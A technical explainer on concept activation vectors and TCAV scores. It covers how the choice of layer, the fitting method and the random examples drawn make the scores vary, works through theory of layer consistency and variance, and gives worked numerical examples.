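# Layer Choice and Run-to-Run Variability of Concept Activation Vectors

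## How concept activation vectors are computed, and where layer and chance enter

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that represents a concept people can name, such as "striped" or "red". Researchers use it to estimate how much a network's predictions depend on that concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, along with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a procedure that scores this dependence from 0 to 1. For instance, a score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that a small step in the "striped" direction raises the network's zebra output for 90% of zebra photographs. The method works without retraining the network, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the network's class labels.

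To compute a concept activation vector, the analyst has to pick one layer of the network and draw a set of unrelated examples to contrast with the concept. A different layer or a different draw gives a different vector, and often a different score. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, describe a practitioner who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and who would conclude from the first that the concept matters and from the second that it has no consistent effect.

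### Layers and activations

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list, called the layer's activations. In an image classifier, the last layer computes one number per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. A layer with $m$ activations maps each image to a point in an $m$-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

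Splitting the network at layer $l$ gives two functions: $f_l$, which turns an input $x$ into activations $f_l(x)$, and $h_{l,k}$, which turns those activations into the logit of class $k$. Convolutional layers, common in image networks, output a grid of width $w$ and height $h$ with $c$ numbers at each position. Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into a single vector of $m = w \times h \times c$ entries. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 entries for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and more than a million for the last layer of a newer model.

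### The procedure, with zebras and stripes

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether "striped" matters to the class "zebra". The analyst collects a set of concept examples, which show striped things of any kind, and a set of $N$ random examples, chosen without regard to stripes. Kim and colleagues found that 30 concept examples were enough in some cases. The analyst then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer, so that each image becomes a point in the same activation space.

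Next the analyst fits a linear classifier to separate the clouds. The classifier computes $w \cdot a + b$ for an activation vector $a$ and assigns $a$ to the concept if the result is positive. The boundary, where $w \cdot a + b = 0$, is a hyperplane. The vector $w$ is normal (perpendicular) to this hyperplane and points to the striped side. Scaled to length 1, $w$ is the CAV, written $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ at layer $l$.

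Only now do the zebra photographs come in. For each one, the analyst computes the concept sensitivity, the rate at which the zebra logit changes when the activations move along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l .$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the logit rises with each activation separately, and the dot product with the CAV combines these rates into one. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's inputs $X_k$ for which the result is positive:

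$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\text{number of inputs } x \text{ in } X_k \text{ with } S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0}{\text{number of all inputs in } X_k} .$$

A score near 1 means that the concept pushes almost every zebra image towards "zebra", a score near 0 means that it pushes almost none of them that way, and a score of 0.5 is roughly neutral.

In a toy layer with two activations, if the gradient for one photograph is $(2, -1)$ and the CAV is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the sensitivity is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, and the photograph counts as positive. If the CAV turns by about 21 degrees, to $(0.28, 0.96)$, the sensitivity becomes $0.56 - 0.96 = -0.4$, and the photograph no longer counts, even though the network and the photograph are the same. Because the score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, a small turn of the CAV can change the count only for photographs whose sensitivity is weak.

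Captum, an open-source interpretability library, follows the same steps. The user supplies a list of layer names, and the code flattens each layer's activations, trains a separate classifier on them and stores the classifier's weights as that layer's CAV, with no constraint linking the CAVs of different layers.

### Ways of fitting the vector

With only a hundred or so points in a space of a hundred thousand dimensions, infinitely many hyperplanes separate the two sets of points without error, unless the points happen to lie in some special arrangement. The direction of the CAV therefore depends heavily on the rule for choosing among these hyperplanes.

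The original code defaults to a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a boundary with a wide margin on both sides. With label $t_i = +1$ for the $n$ concept examples and $t_i = -1$ for the $N$ random ones, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, write its objective as

$$\min_{w,b} \; \frac{1}{n+N} \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - t_i(w \cdot a_i + b)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2 .$$

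The first term penalises points that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, the second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The code minimises this objective by stochastic gradient descent, which visits the examples in random order and adjusts the weights slightly after each one. Two fits to identical data can therefore produce slightly different vectors.

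Logistic regression is the other common classifier. It models the probability that a point belongs to the concept as $1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)})$ and finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. This penalty makes the best solution unique, as Wenkmann and Garreau note, so a solver that runs to convergence adds practically no randomness of its own.

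The difference-of-means CAV is the mean activation of the concept examples minus that of the random examples, $\mu_c - \mu_r$, so it needs no optimisation. In a Cambridge master's dissertation, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Martin (2019) compared ways to make TCAV more stable and recommended this one for reducing the variance of the scores and for its robustness to small changes in the examples. Pahde and colleagues derive the same vector by regressing each activation on the concept label. The slope is $\mathrm{cov}(a,t)/\sigma_t^2$, which reduces to the difference of means when there are two labels. They call the result PatternCAV.

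The choice between a classifier's weights and a difference of means matters because the direction that best separates the examples need not be the direction in which the concept moves the activations. For example, multiplying one activation by $\gamma$ multiplies the corresponding entry of $\mu_c - \mu_r$ by $\gamma$, but it divides the weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by $\gamma$, since $(w/\gamma)(\gamma a) = wa$ leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Pahde and colleagues compared SVM weights with differences of means in all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, on three datasets where they controlled the concept. The SVM separated the examples better, but the difference of means was closer to the true concept direction at every layer. They computed that reference direction from pairs of images with and without the concept, which is similar to taking a difference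 of means and so gives that method some advantage. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat high classifier accuracy as proof that a CAV points the right way.

FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, first averages all the examples together and then takes the vector from this overall mean to the concept mean. One line of algebra relates it to the previous method:

$$\mu_c - \frac{n\mu_c + N\mu_r}{n+N} = \frac{N}{n+N}\,(\mu_c - \mu_r) .$$

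The factor $N/(n+N)$ is positive, so the two vectors point in the same direction. Every concept sensitivity therefore has the same sign under both, and the TCAV scores are identical. This holds for any set of examples and any $n$ and $N$.

FastCAV agrees with the SVM only under strong assumptions: both clouds must be Gaussian with equal spread in all directions, and nearly every example must help determine the SVM's boundary, which becomes likely in very high dimensions. On real networks, Schmalwasser and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity between FastCAV and SVM vectors of 0.81 to 0.90 across seven models, or angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. Two unrelated directions in spaces of this size would have a cosine near zero, so the methods largely agree, but a gap of 30 degrees can still flip the sign of weak sensitivities. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows how the fitting method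 affects scores for the concept "dog" in ResNet50, whose 1,000 classes include 117 dog breeds. Scores from different methods rose and fell together across the classes but were not equal, and they stayed close to 0.5 for most classes unrelated to dogs.

### Repeated runs and the null score

Any two sets of images yield a CAV and a score, even if both sets are random and the vector is meaningless. To guard against this pitfall in their method, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, "typically 500", each time against a new batch of random examples. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, with a stricter threshold (a Bonferroni correction) because they test two hypotheses. In GoogleNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for the zebra class at a middle layer, and the test removed it.

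Averaging the scores $T_1, \dots, T_s$ from $s$ runs gives the multi-run TCAV score,

$$T_{\text{multi}} = \frac{1}{s} \sum_{j=1}^{s} T_j .$$

According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the official implementation splits a pool of $R$ random examples into $s$ separate subsets of $N = R/s$ each, so with a fixed pool, more runs mean fewer random examples per run. In practice, the number of runs can be far below 500. For example, the sample call in the instructions for Kim and colleagues' code sets it to 2.

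Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, use a different baseline. They train 30 CAVs for a concept, with the same concept examples and a new random set each time. They also train random CAVs to separate one random set from another, and the mean TCAV score of these random CAVs is the null score. A concept passes if Welch's t-test, which does not assume that the two groups have equal spread, finds a difference between concept scores and random scores at $p < 0.01$. The null score is often very close to 0.5 because swapping two random sets of equal size reverses the vector and flips the sign of every nonzero sensitivity, which makes positive and negative signs equally likely. Sensitivities of exactly zero count as not positive, so they pull the null score below 0.5.

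A concept can pass the t-test even when its score varies widely between runs. For example, if 500 runs have a mean score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is $0.10/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.0045$. The mean is then about 4.5 standard errors above 0.5, so the concept passes. Yet if the scores follow a normal distribution, about 42% of single runs fall below 0.5. The t-test guards against meaningless vectors, but it doesn't show that a single run's result will repeat. It also doesn't show that the result holds for other layers or networks, since all 500 runs use the same layer of the same network.

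### What the original paper did about layers

Kim and colleagues describe their formula as applicable at any layer and give no rule for choosing one. They computed scores at all layers of GoogleNet and at the last three layers of Inception V3, a later network in the same family, and plotted them side by side. They interpreted scores near the logits as showing a more direct influence on the prediction. The pattern across layers differed by concept. Stripes affected the zebra class in earlier layers, while a race concept gave a stronger signal for the class "ping-pong ball" close to the output.

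They also used the held-out accuracy of the linear classifiers as a rough guide to where a network learns a concept. Colours were easy to separate throughout the network, and objects and people became easier to separate in higher layers. *Probing the Probes* advises against relying on accuracy alone, so the layer with the highest accuracy is not necessarily the best choice. The paper recommends checking directly how well the vector matches the concept.

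At the penultimate layer, the last before the final linear map to the class outputs, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient and the sensitivity are the same for every input. A single CAV's score can therefore only be 0 or 1, not a fraction in between. Nicolson and colleagues exclude this layer for that reason.

### Four sources of variation

The subscripts in $S_{C,k,l}$ identify the concept, the class and the layer. The value also depends on the examples used to fit the CAV, the fitting method and how the network was trained, but the notation omits these.

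The layer is chosen, so repeating the computation at one layer does not average out the effect of that choice. The vector also varies by chance, depending on which examples are drawn. Most procedures redraw only the random examples and keep the concept examples fixed, but *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats both as random samples. Drawing more examples makes the vector more stable, although the variance of the score may not shrink.

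The fitting procedure affects a CAV through the analyst's choice of method and penalty, and through chance if the optimiser is random. Experiments can easily mix the optimiser's randomness with that of drawing the examples. When Schmalwasser and colleagues repeat an SVM fit, both the random examples and the optimiser's path change, while repeated FastCAV fits differ only in the random examples. Pahde and colleagues report that classifier-based CAVs are sensitive to "random seeds", but the seed in their two-dimensional demonstration redraws the data points, so it shows the effect of the examples drawn, not of the optimiser.

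The model seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. The usual analysis holds it fixed; Schnoor and colleagues, for example, assume that $f_l$ and $h_{l,k}$ are deterministic. Training the same architecture from another seed gives layers with the same names and sizes, but the seventeenth activation of a layer in one network has no particular relation to the seventeenth in the other. TCAV scores from the two networks are still comparable, but the angle between their CAVs is meaningless unless the activations are matched first.

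Vectors from two layers of a single network are also hard to compare, usually because they differ in length, and the dot product is undefined for vectors of unequal length. The ResNet50 layers that Schmalwasser and colleagues examined have 341,197 activations on average, against 100,352 after the last convolutional layer. Equal length would not help much, since each layer computes new quantities and the coordinates do not correspond. In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) train a separate compression network for each layer and then a further network that aligns the compressed vectors, so any similarity they measure is partly a product of that training. Scores are easier to compare across layers, but two layers can both give 0.9 for quite different directions. A direct comparison has to propagate the effect of the earlier vector through the layers in between and check whether the resulting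 change points in the same direction as the later vector.

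## Theory: can one concept have matching directions in two layers?

Nicolson and colleagues give such a comparison a precise form. Let $a$ be the activations that an input produces at the earlier of two layers, and let $f$ be the part of the network that turns them into the activations of the later layer. A CAV $v_1$ at the earlier layer and a CAV $v_2$ at the later one have layer consistency if, for every input,

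$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 .$$

In words, adding $v_1$ at the earlier layer and running the network forward gives the same later-layer activations as adding $v_2$ at the later layer. The rest of the network then receives the same input, so each class output changes by the same amount either way.

The equation depends on the lengths of both vectors, but a CAV specifies only a direction. In their experiments, Nicolson and colleagues therefore set the length of each added vector, typically to 1% of the average length of the activation vectors at its layer. This also keeps the shifted activations within the range the network normally handles.

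### Exact consistency needs a periodic function plus a linear one

Nicolson and colleagues prove that only one kind of function allows exact consistency: $f$ has to be the sum of a linear function and a periodic one that repeats with every step of $v_1$. A short proof starts from any matrix $M$ with $Mv_1 = v_2$, such as $M = v_2 v_1^\top / \lVert v_1 \rVert^2$. Define $g(a) = f(a) - Ma$. Then

$$g(a + v_1) = f(a + v_1) - Ma - Mv_1 = f(a) + v_2 - Ma - v_2 = g(a),$$

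so $g$ has period $v_1$, and $f(a) = g(a) + Ma$. Conversely, any function of this form satisfies the definition with $v_2 = Mv_1$, provided that $Mv_1$ is not zero. The original proof takes a longer route, through the derivative of $f$, and so needs $f$ to be differentiable. The subtraction does not need that, which helps because many networks have kinks. Both proofs assume that the equation holds for every possible activation vector, including those that no real image produces.

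The condition restricts $f$ only along $v_1$. The function $g$ can vary freely in the perpendicular directions, and a function that is constant along $v_1$ counts as periodic. For example, $f(a_1, a_2) = a_1 + a_2^2$ is not linear, but a step of $(1, 0)$ always raises it by 1, so $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = 1$ are consistent.

A purely linear layer always has consistent vectors, since $v_2 = Mv_1$ works for any $v_1$ that $M$ does not send to zero. This can fail for common nonlinear functions. Many networks apply $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ to each activation separately. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the ReLU's output by 1, adding 1 to $-0.4$ raises it by 0.6, and adding 1 to $-3$ does nothing, so no single $v_2$ matches all three cases. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, has no consistent vectors because the same step changes the output less where the curve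 is flatter.

Nicolson and colleagues concede that a neural network can, in principle, approximate a suitable periodic function. They think its period is unlikely to point exactly along a CAV, but they don't prove that this cannot happen.

A result about extrapolation strengthens their case. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that far along any direction, a ReLU network's output approaches a straight line, while the output of a network built on tanh, another S-shaped curve, approaches a constant. Under layer consistency, $k$ steps along $v_1$ change the later activations by $kv_2$, which grows without limit. A tanh network levels off, so it cannot have consistent vectors. In a ReLU network, the later activations would have to change in the same way over every step along $v_1$. Since they also approach a straight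 line, they would have to follow one from the start, changing at the constant rate $v_2$ along every line parallel to $v_1$. Each ReLU that switches on or off along such a line normally changes that rate, and a large image network has many ReLUs between two layers.

These arguments involve moving along $v_1$ far beyond the activations of real inputs. Within the normal range, a network can be nearly linear, and its CAVs can then be nearly consistent. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) reports linearity scores close to 1, the maximum, for the maps between adjacent layers of every transformer decoder tested. Much of this linearity comes from copying, because each block in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, adds its output to the vector it receives. The scores fell considerably when that received vector was subtracted. Several nearly linear blocks in a row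 can also produce a clearly nonlinear map.

A linear map can also change a vector's direction. The layers of a transformer's main pathway all have the same number of activations, so the cosine between directions in two of them is at least defined. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees, between the difference-of-means directions at the start and end of the layers where a concept becomes separable. Such a rotation is compatible with layer consistency, which requires only that the network itself map $v_1$ to $v_2$.

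### The TCAV score asks for much less

Layer consistency requires the whole vector of later activations to match. A TCAV score uses only the sign of one number per input. Write $h$ for the map from the later activations to the class output, and $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at a given input. By the chain rule, the concept sensitivities at the two layers are

$$S_1 = \nabla h(f(a)) \cdot Jv_1, \qquad S_2 = \nabla h(f(a)) \cdot v_2 .$$

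If $v_2 = cJv_1$ at an input for some positive number $c$, then $S_2 = cS_1$, so $S_1$ and $S_2$ have the same sign. If this condition holds at every input of the class, even with a different $c$ for each input, the two TCAV scores are equal.

Vectors can therefore fail exact consistency without giving conflicting scores. For example, a sigmoid with a single activation has no consistent vectors, but its slope is positive everywhere, so any positive $v_1$ and any positive $v_2$ give the same sign at every input. Similarly, for small steps, $f(a + v_1) - f(a)$ is close to $Jv_1$, so the consistency error that Nicolson and colleagues measure is above zero whenever $Jv_1$ and $v_2$ differ in length, even if they point the same way.

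The signs can also agree when the directions differ. They conflict only if the gradient $\nabla h$ forms an acute angle with one of $Jv_1$ and $v_2$ and an obtuse angle with the other. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the probability of a conflict would be the angle between the two vectors divided by 180 degrees, or one in six for an angle of 30 degrees. Real gradients are not random, and inputs of the same class often have similar gradients, so at the same angle between the vectors, two layers might agree on every input of one class and on almost none of another.

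Exact consistency does not guarantee matching signs either. For example, if $f(a) = a + 0.5\sin(2\pi a)$ and $v_1 = v_2 = 1$, a full step of 1 always raises $f$ by 1, so the vectors are consistent. But at $a = 0.5$ the slope of $f$ is $1 - \pi$, about $-2.1$, so the two sensitivities have opposite signs. This can happen because consistency is defined by a full step along the CAV, while the TCAV score uses an infinitesimal one. ReLU networks avoid this problem because their periodic part has to be constant along $v_1$.

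The chain-rule condition has to hold at each input, since $J$ changes with the input. Averaging $J$ over many inputs and comparing the result with $v_2$ once is risky. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that such a matrix describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one point, and that an average of many need not behave like any of them. In four open-source language models, they show that the average matrix stretches vectors by noticeably different factors than the individual matrices do.

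### A small network with opposite scores

An example with two activations per layer shows how completely the scores can disagree. The later layer computes

$$b = (\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - 2.5),\; a_2),$$

and the class output is $b_1 - b_2$. All concept examples have activations $(3, 1)$ at the earlier layer, and all random examples have $(0, 0)$. The class inputs all have $a_1$ above 2.5, so the ReLU is switched on and both layers have the gradient $(1, -1)$.

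| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Concept examples | $(3, 1)$ | $(0.5, 1)$ |
| Random examples | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| Difference-of-means CAV | $(3, 1)$ | $(0.5, 1)$ |
| Concept sensitivity | $3 - 1 = 2$ | $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ |
| TCAV score | 1 | 0 |

Scaling the CAVs to length 1 would change the sensitivities but not their signs. An analyst who tested only the earlier layer would conclude that the concept always favours the class, and one who tested only the later layer would conclude that it never does. Neither could detect the disagreement from classifier accuracy, because both layers separate the concept perfectly.

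The conflict comes from the threshold at 2.5. Between the random examples and the concept examples, $a_1$ rises by 3, but the ReLU removes the first 2.5 of that rise, so the later CAV contains only 0.5. The class inputs are already past the threshold, so any further rise in $a_1$ passes through in full. At these inputs $J$ is the identity matrix, so $Jv_1 = (3, 1)$, which is 45 degrees away from $v_2 = (0.5, 1)$.

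Each score correctly describes the effect of a different change. Turning a random example into a concept example lowers the class output from 0 to $-0.5$, which is consistent with the later layer's score. Moving a class input slightly further along the earlier layer's CAV raises its output, which is consistent with the earlier layer's score. For a class input with $a_1$ below 2.5, the ReLU is off, the earlier layer's sensitivity is $-1$, and the layers agree. If 70% of the class inputs were above this threshold, the score would be 0.7 in the earlier layer and 0 in the later one.

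The conflict isn't due to chance, since every draw of examples gives the same vectors. The fitting method doesn't matter much either. With all examples at two points, an SVM's boundary is perpendicular to the line between them, so its CAVs point the same way. The later layer is a penultimate layer, and *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single CAV's score at such a layer can only be 0 or 1. The conflict doesn't depend on this, because replacing the output $b_1 - b_2$ with a nonlinear function that always rises with it, such as $e^{b_1 - b_2}$, leaves every sign unchanged.

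### Different aspects of the concept, or a poor estimate

Two layers of a real network may give opposite scores because they hold different aspects of the concept. Nicolson and colleagues favour this explanation, though they call it speculation. They base it partly on DeepDream, which they used to adjust images to maximise the dot product between a layer's activations and its CAV. For "car" in ResNet50, the earlier layers produced many box-like shapes and nothing recognisable as a car, while later layers produced whole sections of cars. If the earlier CAV stands for boxes and the later one for car parts, a class could respond to them differently, and both scores could be right. The images are suggestive, but they don't show that this difference causes any particular conflict between scores.

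The two-activation network also fits this explanation. Its earlier CAV consists mostly of the first activation and its later CAV mostly of the second, although both come from the same examples.

The other explanation is that at least one CAV is a poor estimate of the concept's direction. Classifier weights are especially prone to this because they are affected by variation unrelated to the concept. In a two-dimensional example, Pahde and colleagues added unrelated variation at an angle to the concept direction. This turned the classifier's vector away from the concept direction, while the difference of means stayed aligned with it.

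This weakness can produce a conflict even across a linear layer. Suppose the concept and random activations form two Gaussian clouds with variance 1 in each activation, and their means differ by $(1, 1)$. The next layer only doubles the first activation, so $b = (2a_1, a_2)$, and the class output is again $b_1 - b_2$. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1, 1)$ at the earlier layer and $(0.5, 1)$ at the later one, because doubling an activation halves the weight it needs. The gradient of the class output is $(2, -1)$ at the earlier layer and $(1, -1)$ at the later one, so the sensitivities are 1 and $-0.5$, and the TCAV scores are 1 and 0. Using the difference of means as the direction instead gives $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$, with a sensitivity of 1 at both layers.

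That agreement is expected because a linear layer maps the mean of its input activations to the mean of its output activations. Difference-of-means CAVs computed from the same examples are therefore exactly consistent across the layer. If classifier-based CAVs conflict across a nearly linear stretch of a network, the fitting method is a likely cause. Across a strongly nonlinear stretch, difference-of-means CAVs can conflict too, as the threshold example shows.

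Experiments on trained networks suggest that the fitting method accounts for part of the mismatch. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) built vectors from pairs of nearby examples on opposite sides of the boundary between two concepts. In a vision transformer, these vectors were typically more consistent between layers than classifier-based CAVs for the same concepts. Aslam and colleagues found that difference-of-means CAVs made scores more consistent across the layers of a network's final block, but agreement with the penultimate layer still declined gradually towards earlier layers. That decline could reflect a real change in what the layers represent. Agreement between two CAVs also doesn't prove that they are good estimates, because both can share the same error.

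What an analyst should do about conflicting scores depends on why they conflict. He et al. acknowledge that early layers capture edges and textures while deeper ones capture higher-level concepts, yet they attribute disagreement between scores mainly to computing each CAV separately. They train their combined vector partly to reduce the variance of the scores across layers. Reducing this variance helps if the disagreement comes from poor estimates, but removes information if it comes from a real difference between layers. In the two-activation network, for example, equal scores would hide the threshold.

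Some checks can narrow down the cause. If new random examples change the sign of the disagreement, the estimates are too noisy. If the disagreement disappears when the analyst replaces classifier weights with differences of means, the fitting method probably caused it. If the disagreement remains after both changes, the analyst can compute $Jv_1$ at each class input and see whether this vector points away from $v_2$ everywhere or only at some inputs, as it would around a threshold. None of these checks would reveal a flaw in the concept examples, such as stripes that appear only on animals.

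Classifier accuracy is a poor substitute for these checks. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma and found that a ruler in the photograph appeared to favour a malignant prediction at one layer and to count against it at a later one. The two layers' classifiers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the researchers drew no conclusion about the effect of rulers.

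## Theory: how much scores vary when the vector is trained again

Noise in the estimated vectors is one reason two layers can disagree, and it can also make a single layer's scores vary between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how fast this noise shrinks as an analyst adds random examples, and Schnoor and colleagues worked out how it affects TCAV scores. The two groups agree on most of the mathematics but give opposite advice on how to use a fixed number of examples.

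### The vector settles at a rate of 1/N

Wenkmann and Garreau hold the $n$ concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, $N$, grow. This matches common practice, since people have to collect concept images by hand, while random images can come from any large dataset. They measure instability with the CAV variance, which is the sum of the variances of the vector's coordinates across runs.

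The difference-of-means CAV, $\mu_c - \mu_r$, is the easiest case. With the concept examples fixed, only $\mu_r$ changes between runs, and the variance of an average of $N$ independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by $N$. The CAV variance is therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_r)}{N},$$

where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance matrix of the random examples' activations and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds up its diagonal entries. This formula is exact for every $N$. The value depends on the length of the vector, however. With equal numbers of concept and random examples, a FastCAV vector is half as long as the difference of means and has a quarter of its variance, although both give identical TCAV scores. Comparing two methods by their CAV variance makes sense only after scaling their vectors to the same length.

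Logistic regression has no such simple formula, and with $n$ fixed the two classes become more and more unbalanced. Wenkmann and Garreau adapt earlier work on this situation, including *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (2022) by Goldman and Zhang. As $N$ grows, the fitted weights $w_N$ approach a fixed vector $w_\infty$. To see which one, give each random activation $a$ the weight $e^{w_\infty \cdot a}$, so that the random examples most like the concept count the most. The weighted mean of the random examples then equals

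$$\mu_c - \frac{\lambda}{n} w_\infty,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, $w_\infty$ is simply the vector that moves the weighted mean onto the concept mean. The concept examples affect the limit only through their mean and their number, so the shape of their cloud makes no difference.

If the random activations are Gaussian, the equation has an explicit solution:

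$$w_\infty = \left(\Sigma_r + \tfrac{\lambda}{n} I\right)^{-1} (\mu_c - \mu_r).$$

This vector points in the same direction as the difference of means if the random activations spread equally in all directions, and in nearly the same direction if the penalty is very strong. Otherwise the two methods converge to different directions. A small CAV variance is therefore not evidence that the vector represents the concept well.

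### The four assumptions

Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem for logistic regression has four assumptions. First, the random activations must surround the concept mean, so that in every direction from it, some minimum share of them lies at least some minimum distance away. If they all lay on one side, an unpenalised classifier could keep improving its fit by increasing its weights without limit. Second, $N e^{b}$ must approach a constant, where $b$ is the classifier's intercept when activations are measured from the concept mean. This means that the classifier's odds for the concept at that point must fall in proportion to $1/N$ as random examples accumulate. Third, the fitted weights must approach a single vector. Fourth, extreme activations must be rare enough for certain exponential averages to be finite. Gaussian and bounded activations satisfy this condition, but heavier-tailed distributions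 may not.

Ideally, the convergence stated in the second and third assumptions would be proved rather than assumed. The first assumption matters less than it seems, because the proof uses only the other three and the penalty keeps the weights finite.

For the first assumption, Wenkmann and Garreau show a two-dimensional plot of activations from a small network that predicts income, with points on all sides of the mean. They also supply code for a numerical check. A plot like this can reveal a violation but can't rule one out, since the points might all lie on one side of the mean in some other direction. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has 100,352 activations, far too many for a few hundred random examples to surround the concept mean. When there are fewer points than dimensions, some hyperplane through the mean almost always has all of them on one side. The assumption may still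 hold, because it concerns the underlying distribution and not the sample. But the theorem describes what happens when $N$ grows and the dimension stays fixed, and a typical image experiment is far from that limit. Support for the 1/N rate at practical sample sizes therefore has to come from experiments, and Wenkmann and Garreau do find approximately that rate in theirs.

### How large the variance is

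Under these assumptions, the vector's error is asymptotically normal:

$$\sqrt{N}\,(w_N - w_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = H^{-1} V H^{-1}.$$

For large $N$, the fitted vector is thus approximately Gaussian around $w_\infty$, with a spread that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the errors also satisfy uniform integrability, a condition that rules out rare but enormous errors, the CAV variance is approximately $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/N$, so using ten times as many random examples reduces it to about a tenth.

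The matrix $V$ measures how much the weighted random examples vary, and $H$ measures how strongly the data and the penalty constrain the weights. A stronger penalty increases $H$ and so reduces the variance. $V$ contains the squares of the example weights $e^{w_\infty \cdot a}$, so a few random examples that resemble the concept can dominate it. The further the concept lies from most of the random examples, the rarer and more influential such examples become. Goldman and Zhang note that the variance grows exponentially with the number of standard deviations between the concept mean and the random mean.

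To estimate the size of this effect in a simple case, suppose that the random activations are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, that the concept mean lies $D$ standard deviations from their centre, and that there is no penalty. The formula then gives the logistic CAV a variance of $e^{D^2}/N$ in each coordinate perpendicular to the concept direction, which is $2.7/N$ at one standard deviation, $55/N$ at two and about $8{,}100/N$ at three. The difference-of-means CAV has the same average direction and length here, but its variance per coordinate is $1/N$ at any distance. Both variances fall as $1/N$, but the logistic CAV for a very distinctive concept may need thousands of times as many random examples to become equally stable. A penalty narrows this gap.

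Wenkmann and Garreau state a similar theorem for the linear SVM, but it has a weakness. The SVM objective averages the loss over all $n+N$ examples, so when $n$ is fixed and $N$ grows, the concept examples' share of it tends to zero. In the limit, a zero vector with an intercept of $-1$ has no loss and no penalty, so it is optimal. The vector's variance may then fall only because the vector is shrinking, which would be little evidence that its direction is stable. The zero vector also violates the theorem's condition that the classifier's outputs vary continuously around the margin.

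Another theorem in the same paper avoids this problem by giving the two classes equal weight. It covers concept activation regions, a generalisation of CAVs that allows curved boundaries, and a linear SVM without an intercept is a special case. The argument is short. If no activation vector is longer than $K$, replacing one random example moves the CAV by at most $2K/(\lambda N)$. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance by half the sum of the expected squared movements, taken over all the random examples:

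$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot N \cdot \left(\frac{2K}{\lambda N}\right)^2 = \frac{2K^2}{\lambda^2 N}.$$

No surrounding condition or limiting argument is necessary. The bound can be very loose, though, if the penalty is weak.

All these results treat the concept examples as given. Schnoor and colleagues also let them vary, and for the difference-of-means CAV the covariance becomes

$$\frac{\Sigma_r}{N} + \frac{\Sigma_c}{n},$$

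where $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance of the concept activations. More random examples have no effect on the second term. For instance, suppose that both kinds of activation have the same total variance $v$ and that there are 30 concept examples. Raising $N$ from 30 to 300 reduces the CAV variance from $0.067v$ to $0.037v$, and no number of random examples can bring it below $0.033v$.

### Sensitivities settle, but their signs may not

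For an input with gradient $g$, the concept sensitivity is a linear function of the CAV, so for large $N$ it is also approximately normal, with variance $g^\top \Sigma g / N$. If an analyst reported average sensitivities, more random examples would steadily make them more reliable.

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each class input's sensitivity, so each input counts as either 1 or 0. Consider an input whose sensitivity would be exactly zero if the CAV were trained with unlimited random examples. With a finite number $N$, its estimated sensitivity follows a bell curve centred on zero. Increasing $N$ makes the curve narrower, but half of it always lies above zero, so the input remains equally likely to count as 1 or 0.

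Wenkmann and Garreau call inputs with a sensitivity at or near zero "borderline points". In many of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off while the CAV variance kept falling. They offer borderline points as an intuitive explanation for this but don't prove it.

The effect on the whole class depends on whether the votes change together, which they often do because a single CAV determines all of them. If the sensitivities of two neutral inputs have correlation $\rho$ between runs, their votes have covariance $\arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$ for any $N$. If a tenth of the images in a class are neutral and their votes all flip together, the score jumps by 0.1 between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the votes flip independently and the class has 100 images, the standard deviation is only 0.016. Testing more class images would reduce the standard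 deviation in the independent case, but not when all the votes flip together.

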